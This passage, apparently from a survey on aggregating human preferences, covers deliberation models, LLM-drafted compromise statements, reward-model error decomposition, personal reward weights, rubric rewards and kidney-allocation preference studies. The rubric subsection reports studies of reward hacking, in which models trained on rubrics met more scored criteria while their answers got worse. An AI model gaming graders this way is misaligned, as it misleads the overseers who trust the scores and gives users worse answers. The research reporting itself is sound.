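With three options, a listener who hears the exact reverse of their own ranking disagrees on all three pairs. At a bias of 0.8, the penalty is 1.8 for keeping their ranking, 1.6 for changing the order of one pair, and 3.4 for changing two, so the listener changes one. If the two rankings differ on only one or two pairs, the listener's lowest penalty comes from keeping their own. People therefore stop changing their rankings once no two people have exactly opposite ones. The three rankings in a Condorcet cycle meet this condition, so a group can get stuck there.

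In Sahrani's simulations, 51 people started with random rankings of three options. No cycles remained when the bias was below 0.73, whichever distance measure was used. With the pair-based measure and a bias between about 0.73 and 0.85, groups that started without a cycle could end up with one.

These results show that discussion doesn't guarantee coherent majorities, but they are weak evidence about real polls. The simulated people announce rankings without giving reasons or learning anything about the options. Sahrani therefore built another model, in which people also exchange beliefs about where candidates stand on the issues. Cycles became rarer and $S$ rose. Sahrani then tested the part of this model that deals with policy opinions on data from America in One Room, a large deliberation experiment. It predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than the assumption that nobody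 had changed their mind.

Discussion might also distort preferences in ways that $S$ doesn't detect, for instance by pushing everyone towards the views of the most confident speakers. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They had 2,601 observations, each of one small group's attitudes on one issue:

| Possible distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred |
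|---|---|
| Attitudes within the group became more alike | 59.5% |
| The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% |
| The average moved towards the initial view of men, or of members with more education or income | 44.7% to 48.5% |

The average effects were tiny, even though the typical participant's attitude moved by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of attitudes within a group shrank by 0.013, and the group's average moved 0.022 away from the nearer extreme. Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, co-authored this study and the two on single-peakedness, so independent replications would be useful.

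### Writing new options during the discussion

Luskin and colleagues credit these results partly to the rules of a deliberative poll. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and nobody votes before the final questionnaire. The same rules make it hard for a group to develop a compromise, because that requires people to propose something and find out who would accept it. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences allow more of this, since participants usually write recommendations together. But having to agree on a text gives participants a reason to overstate their agreement.

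Language models can draft new options without asking the group to negotiate every word. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) wrote candidate group statements from participants' written opinions, then revised them after the participants ranked and criticised them.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies a similar procedure to political parties, whose official positions can hide disagreement among their own representatives. Software agents represent individual lawmakers, whose positions are recovered from institutional records. A language model acting as mediator collects the agents' views on a bill, identifies where they agree and disagree, and drafts a "bridging statement". Each agent rates how well the draft represents its lawmaker's view and lists what the mediator should keep, add or correct. The mediator then revises the draft, and the process repeats.

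This removes the limit of a fixed list, because an objection can introduce a distinction that nobody had written down. If the street's traders objected to "two car-free days", for example, a revised draft could specify weekends. But approval from simulated lawmakers is at best a prediction of what real ones would accept, and rating a statement highly for representation doesn't mean preferring it to other policies. A mediator that seeks high ratings from everyone might also drop the detail that divides people. "The town should have some car-free days" would probably offend fewer residents and traders than any particular plan, but it covers both C and D, so the town would still have to choose between them.

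To find out whether a drafted option is a real compromise, researchers would have to ask the people affected to rank it alongside the original options. They would also need to ask what each person thinks the new option involves, since a vague option, such as an agreement to share "some" revenue, can rank first because people interpret it differently.

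## What reward models gain and lose from more features

Adding features to a reward model can't change annotators' answers, because they have already made their choices. Reward models therefore show what extra features do when answers stay the same, whereas adding detail to a conjoint profile can change how people answer.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One part arises because the features merge responses that people tell apart, and the other because no single score fits people's pooled preferences. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second.

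### Splitting the error

For a pair of responses to one prompt, let $\bar p$ be the share of answers that favour one of them, and let $q$ be the share that the model predicts from the gap between its scores. The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

$$-\bar p\log q-(1-\bar p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q=\bar p$. Any other prediction adds an excess of

$$D(\bar p\,\|\,q)=\bar p\log\frac{\bar p}{q}+(1-\bar p)\log\frac{1-\bar p}{1-q}.$$

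This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two shares are equal and positive otherwise.

Let $\tilde p$ again be the average of $\bar p$ over all sampled pairs with the same features. Since $\log(\bar p/q)=\log(\bar p/\tilde p)+\log(\tilde p/q)$, the excess equals

$$D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)+\bar p\log\frac{\tilde p}{q}+(1-\bar p)\log\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-q}.$$

Pairs with the same features have the same $\tilde p$ and the same $q$. Only $\bar p$ varies among them, and its average is $\tilde p$. Averaging over all pairs therefore gives

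$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts every pair perfectly. "Embedding" is the usual name for the list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. The embedding loss depends on the features and on which responses are in the sample, and no choice of scores can reduce it. The agreement cost also depends on the scores.

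In the street example, suppose again that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their utilities as scores, that the four plans are equally common, and that the town fits a separate score to each cell. The table gives averages over the six pairs of plans, on a scale where a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69:

| Description | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
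| Number of car-free days | 0.105 | 0.002 | 0.107 | A |
| Weekdays and weekend days | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 | C |

Almost all of the embedding loss comes from the pair C and D, where the coarse model predicts that 50% of answers will favour C, but 99% do. The finer description removes this loss, but the agreement cost rises because no set of scores can match all the win rates. C wins 43% of the time against A, and A wins 65% of the time against D. Scores that matched both figures would predict that C beats D 58% of the time, not 99%. The majorities form no cycle here, so an agreement cost can arise without one.

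### Three responses in a cycle

Dong and colleagues illustrate the argument with three responses and two yes-or-no features. Response 1 has the features (1, 0), response 2 has (0, 1) and response 3 has (1, 1). Two-thirds of the answers favour 1 over 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1.

With only the first feature, responses 1 and 3 share a cell and must tie. Response 2 loses to response 1 two-thirds of the time and to response 3 one-third of the time, so the cell wins half of its comparisons with response 2. Every pair looks evenly split, so equal scores fit perfectly and the agreement cost is zero.

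With both features, each response has its own cell and the embedding loss is zero. But a win rate of 2/3 requires a score gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Going round the cycle, the three gaps would have to add up to $3\log 2$, whereas the gaps between any three scores add up to zero:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0.$$

The best the model can do is to give all three responses the same score.

So the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair under either description, with the same excess loss of about 0.057 per pair of different responses. Adding the second feature reveals the cycle and changes this loss from entirely embedding loss to entirely agreement cost.

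### When the two bounds move in opposite directions

Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on each part of the loss moves in the expected direction as the number of features $d$ grows. The average squared error from merging is $e_d=\mathbb E[(\bar p-\tilde p_d)^2]$, and the embedding loss is at least $2e_d$. As $d$ grows, $e_d$ can't rise if every larger description preserves all the distinctions made by the smaller ones. This condition holds if a developer adds features to a fixed list, but it may fail if they train a new embedding for each size.

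The bound on the agreement cost also requires that the model's predictions be no more extreme than the merged win rates. If $\tilde p$ is 2/3 for some pair, the model must predict between 1/3 and 2/3. For a margin $\delta$ below 1/4, the agreement cost is then at least

$$\frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\Big(P-\frac{3e_d}{\delta^2}\Big),\qquad \ell_\delta=\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

Here $P$ is a weighted frequency of cycles among randomly drawn triples of responses, counting only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $2\delta$. Adding features lowers $e_d$ and raises the bound.

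This doesn't prove that the agreement cost itself always rises. If the pooled preferences contain no clear cycles, $P$ is zero and the bound is uninformative. Even with cycles, the bound can be weak. In the example with three responses, $\delta$ can be at most 1/12, so $3/\delta^2$ is at least 432. The bound then becomes positive only once $e_d$ is below about 0.0001, when the merged win rates are typically within about one percentage point of the real ones.

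Merging responses does little harm if everybody values them about equally. Suppose merged responses are at most a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, and nobody's utility changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then $e_d$ is at most $L^2\varepsilon^2/4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ cuts this limit to a quarter. Everybody might value rewordings of one plan about equally. That isn't true of C and D, even though both close the street for two days.

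### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic annotators and three real datasets. The synthetic annotators' preferences combined a shared ranking, tastes that varied between groups and produced cycles, and random noise. The real datasets were joke ratings from Jester, rankings of sushi types, and human judgments of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. The features for the real items were embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders.

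In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew. The total was often, but not always, lowest at an intermediate number. Dong and colleagues conclude that very small and very large sets of features can both be suboptimal, and that the best size depends on the data.

However, a model can always keep the same predictions when features are added to its outcome description. If a new feature splits a cell in two, the model can give both halves the old cell's score. The lowest achievable total loss therefore can't rise as features are added, even if the agreement cost does. Where the measured total did rise, the increase must come from how the scores were fitted or measured.

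Dong and colleagues also examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They kept the trained language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each cell, so nothing adapted to the finer descriptions. In the reward-model tests, they fitted new scores for each description, but used a gradual search that may have stopped short of the best fit.

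Developers often train the features and scores together. Dong and colleagues analyse a version in which each round also makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. They show that neither the merging error nor the frequency of cycles necessarily falls from round to round. The process can settle only when the reward is constant on the data, which means it no longer ranks the responses. The total loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

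### What a low loss leaves out

The loss measures how well a model predicts pairwise choices, not how good its top-ranked outcome is. A model with no features gives every response the same score. Its agreement cost is zero only because it has merged all the disagreement into one cell.

In the street example, as with the Borda order earlier, the fitted scores put C first only because they wrongly predict that C beats A. This part of the error happens to help a town that wants the compromise.

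Loss can also be low when the features miss the distinction that matters most. Suppose C and D each make up one in twenty sampled plans, and A and B are equally common among the rest. Then only one comparison in 200 is between C and D, and the embedding loss from merging them is less than 0.004. A town that judged its features by this loss would see no reason to record which days are car-free, and could end up closing the street on two weekdays.

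Most studies of reward features measure accuracy, the share of choices that a model predicts correctly. They usually measure it on choices held back from training, which can reveal when additional features make predictions worse. A better test would rank new outcomes and ask the people affected what they think of the top-ranked one.

### Shared features with personal weights

Instead of fitting one score to everybody, a developer can learn features that people share and give each person their own weights:

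$$r_i(y)=\theta_i\cdot\phi(y).$$

This has the same form as linear social choice, except that the model also learns $\phi$. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) motivates this model with a question on which people split 51 to 49. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users dissatisfied every time, while giving each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

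The model was tested on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model didn't receive these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. When it learned at least 32 features, its accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model with 32 features predicted about 70% of that user's choices.

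An ordinary reward model with personal weights was less successful. Barreto and colleagues trained its features on everyone's choices without recording who made them, then fitted new weights to each user's ten comparisons. The resulting model did no better than one that ignored the user. Training on pooled choices apparently hadn't preserved the distinctions that divided people, so adjusting the weights afterwards couldn't recover them.

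Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, they kept only the examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, and this selection favours personal weights.

Their theory suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should collect one comparison from each of many people, because error on the training data then best predicts error on new people. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that identifying the mix of preferences takes two comparisons per person, since the goal here is to predict error on new people, not to identify that mix.

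Real people's data have been less encouraging. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide each person's weights into a common part and a personal part:

$$r_i(y)=\phi(y)\cdot V(\bar w+\delta_i).$$

The embedding $\phi(y)$ has 4,096 numbers, and $V$ contains 1 to 20 learned directions in that space. Everyone shares the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_i$ is person $i$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero shows what the personal part contributes.

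*LoRe* (2025) also learns shared directions with personal weights. On choices by 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, the new model predicted 67% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 61% for LoRe and 64% for the pretrained reward model that supplied the embedding. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices correctly, so it had largely memorised them. It nearly matched the pretrained model when it had one direction, but did worse with more directions.

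The whole improvement came from the part of the model shared by everyone. Removing every personal term changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even for the people with the most data, who had each made at least 250 choices. With only five comparisons from a new person, adding personal weights made predictions 1.2 points worse. Personal terms also brought no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset of 1,029 people who typically made only 15 comparisons each.

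Eldagla and colleagues planted personal preferences in data to check whether their method had simply failed to find them. They simulated 60 users, who disagreed about 37% of the response pairs. In one test, a single common direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. When they planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong personal preferences when the embedding represents them, but it might miss weaker ones.

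The embedding may not represent the features that people's preferences actually depend on. It came from a reward model trained to score each response the same way for everyone, and Eldagla and colleagues kept it fixed. Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights on features of this kind didn't help. This could mean that people in these datasets mostly agree, or that the features don't distinguish between the responses people disagree about. Training the features together with the personal weights on the same data would help decide between these explanations.

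The tests with simulated users also showed a limit of LoRe that is unrelated to the number of features. LoRe allows only positive weights that add up to 1, so with a single direction, such as more car-free days, it must give residents and traders the same ranking. Its accuracy with one direction was 51%, no better than chance. Eldagla and colleagues' model, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one direction. LoRe needed two directions to do as well.

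A formatting error had inflated LoRe's published results. Its code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. The brackets played the same role in this real dataset as the green leaflet in the street example. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

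Personal weights are most useful when each person can have their own outcome. A chatbot can give a short answer to one user and a long one to another, but a street can't be open for traders and closed for residents at the same time. Even with perfect scores for each person, the town needs a rule for combining them. Average accuracy over all users can hide a gain or loss for a small group, so it is weak evidence of whether the model has learned what a minority would accept.

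### Features with names

A learned feature is usually a number with no obvious meaning, so it is hard to check whether a reward model represents the distinction behind a compromise. Researchers have tried to solve this with sparse autoencoders, networks that convert an embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. They then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

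*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a language model to name its features. One feature that goes with higher human approval concerns ethical matters such as privacy and respect, and another concerns calculation and programming. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from a small selection of such features. Of the ten most prominent features for telling true statements from false ones, four were about correctness, but one was for concluding or summarising statements.

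With names like these, a town could look for a feature that responds to weekends, but it would still have to check that the feature matches its name. Eldagla and colleagues asked two language models to write pairs of texts that differed in a named quality, then used each model's texts to find that quality's direction in the embedding. The two directions for each quality had an average similarity of 0.67 over six qualities, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions had little in common and were slightly opposed, even though both sets of texts looked correct to a reader.

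### Rubrics

A rubric defines its features in advance, as a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and its verdicts become the feature values. The reward is usually the sum of the points for the criteria met.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when the reward is a sum of points, different patterns of verdicts can get the same reward. With 20 criteria worth one point each, there are over a million possible patterns but only 21 possible totals. Two outcomes can therefore get the same reward even when the features distinguish them.

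Suppose the town gives each plan one point for having some car-free days and one for having some days with cars. Plans A and B get one point each, and C and D get two. The scoring is linear, but a middle option can come first because each criterion depends on whether a plan has any such days, not how many. Adding a point for closing at weekends gives C three points, A and D two, and B one. The compromise, C, now ranks first, but only because someone knew to include a criterion about weekends.

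Yazdani and colleagues replace the fixed points with a method from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, then uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate quality. In tests on medical, scientific and other questions, it raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard reinforcement learning method. But it assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, which is unlikely when one criterion represents the residents' demands and another the traders'.

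More criteria can improve predictions. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), accuracy rose from 69.8% with one criterion to 70.2% with five and 74.4% with 20. The study recommends five as a good balance between accuracy and cost, although most of the gain came from going beyond five. It also warns that longer rubrics are more likely to contain noisy or redundant criteria.

The content of the criteria matters as much as their number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. About 90% rewarded a response for containing something, and about 9% for avoiding something. After training, responses met 42.5% of the "contain" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

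Training can therefore improve the recorded features of an answer while making the rest of it worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric raised a model's coverage score by 5.5 points but lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points, as graded by one judge model. With a second judge, from the same family as the judge used in training, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2. The second judge was also more likely after training than before to accept answers on physicians' criteria that the first judge rejected.

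*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a proof that every finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some true reward. The survey uses this to argue for rubrics over single scores, but the proof is about rubrics. A rubric can't record a preference between responses that get the same verdict on every criterion.

### What people say they use

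Developers can also ask people which features matter to them. Interviewers for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, the study of kidney patients discussed earlier, asked 20 people what should decide who gets a kidney. Almost all mentioned age without prompting, and most considered life expectancy and time on the waiting list relevant. They disagreed about criminal records, obesity and past drinking, and most wanted to ignore how many hours a patient could work.

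People who named the same feature often used it differently. Half the participants applied thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum of the raw numbers can't represent either rule.

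Participants also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some took it as a measure of suffering, and some thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first. These views favor the same patient as long as the longest-waiting patient is also the most urgent, but they favor different patients when a new patient has only a year to live. So, as with Mongin's bridge, people can agree on a feature but disagree about why it matters.

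In difficult cases, some participants gave each patient points and compared the totals, while others decided by the one feature they considered most important. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, two participants counted dependents only if the dependents were likely to be young. During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, often while explaining their reasons.

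*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people's choices change over time. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which recurred in every session with the order of patients and features shuffled. The analysis included 19 people in a study with four features per patient and 52 in a study with five.

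People changed their usual answer about 1% of the time on choices where nearly everyone agreed. On the choices meant to be controversial, they changed it 5% to 10% of the time in the study with four features and 12% to 14% of the time in the study with five. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

More features didn't clearly make people less consistent. In four of the repeated choices, the patients differed on all five features. Answers were 99% stable for one of these choices and 86% to 88% stable for the other three. Stability depended more on how close the decision was. People changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, and they took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

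Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two models agreed, using logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear Bradley-Terry model:

| Models compared | Four features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person with a fixed rule, two sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
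| One real participant, two sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Two real participants | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Even a perfectly consistent person would seem to change a little between sessions, because 60 choices don't determine a model exactly. But models from two sessions with the same person agreed only about five points more often than models of two different people. The real gap is probably larger, since the models of different people were fitted to more data, from all of each person's sessions. Still, a developer who surveys each person once may mistake some passing variation for a lasting difference in values.

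Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, returned to these choices with a model that learns how each person transforms each feature before adding them up. It can learn a threshold, or a rule under which one feature matters only for certain values of another. The table gives average accuracy on held-out choices, with a separate model for each person:

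| Model | Four features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned transformations | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The learned transformations barely improved accuracy. For one participant, they raised it from 76% to 78%, well within the variation between repeated tests. But the two models represented this person's preferences differently. With the transformations, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression gave every additional dependent the same weight and missed the interaction between dependents and years of life gained. Two models can therefore predict past choices about equally well but recommend different patients when a new case depends on the weight given to a second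 dependent.
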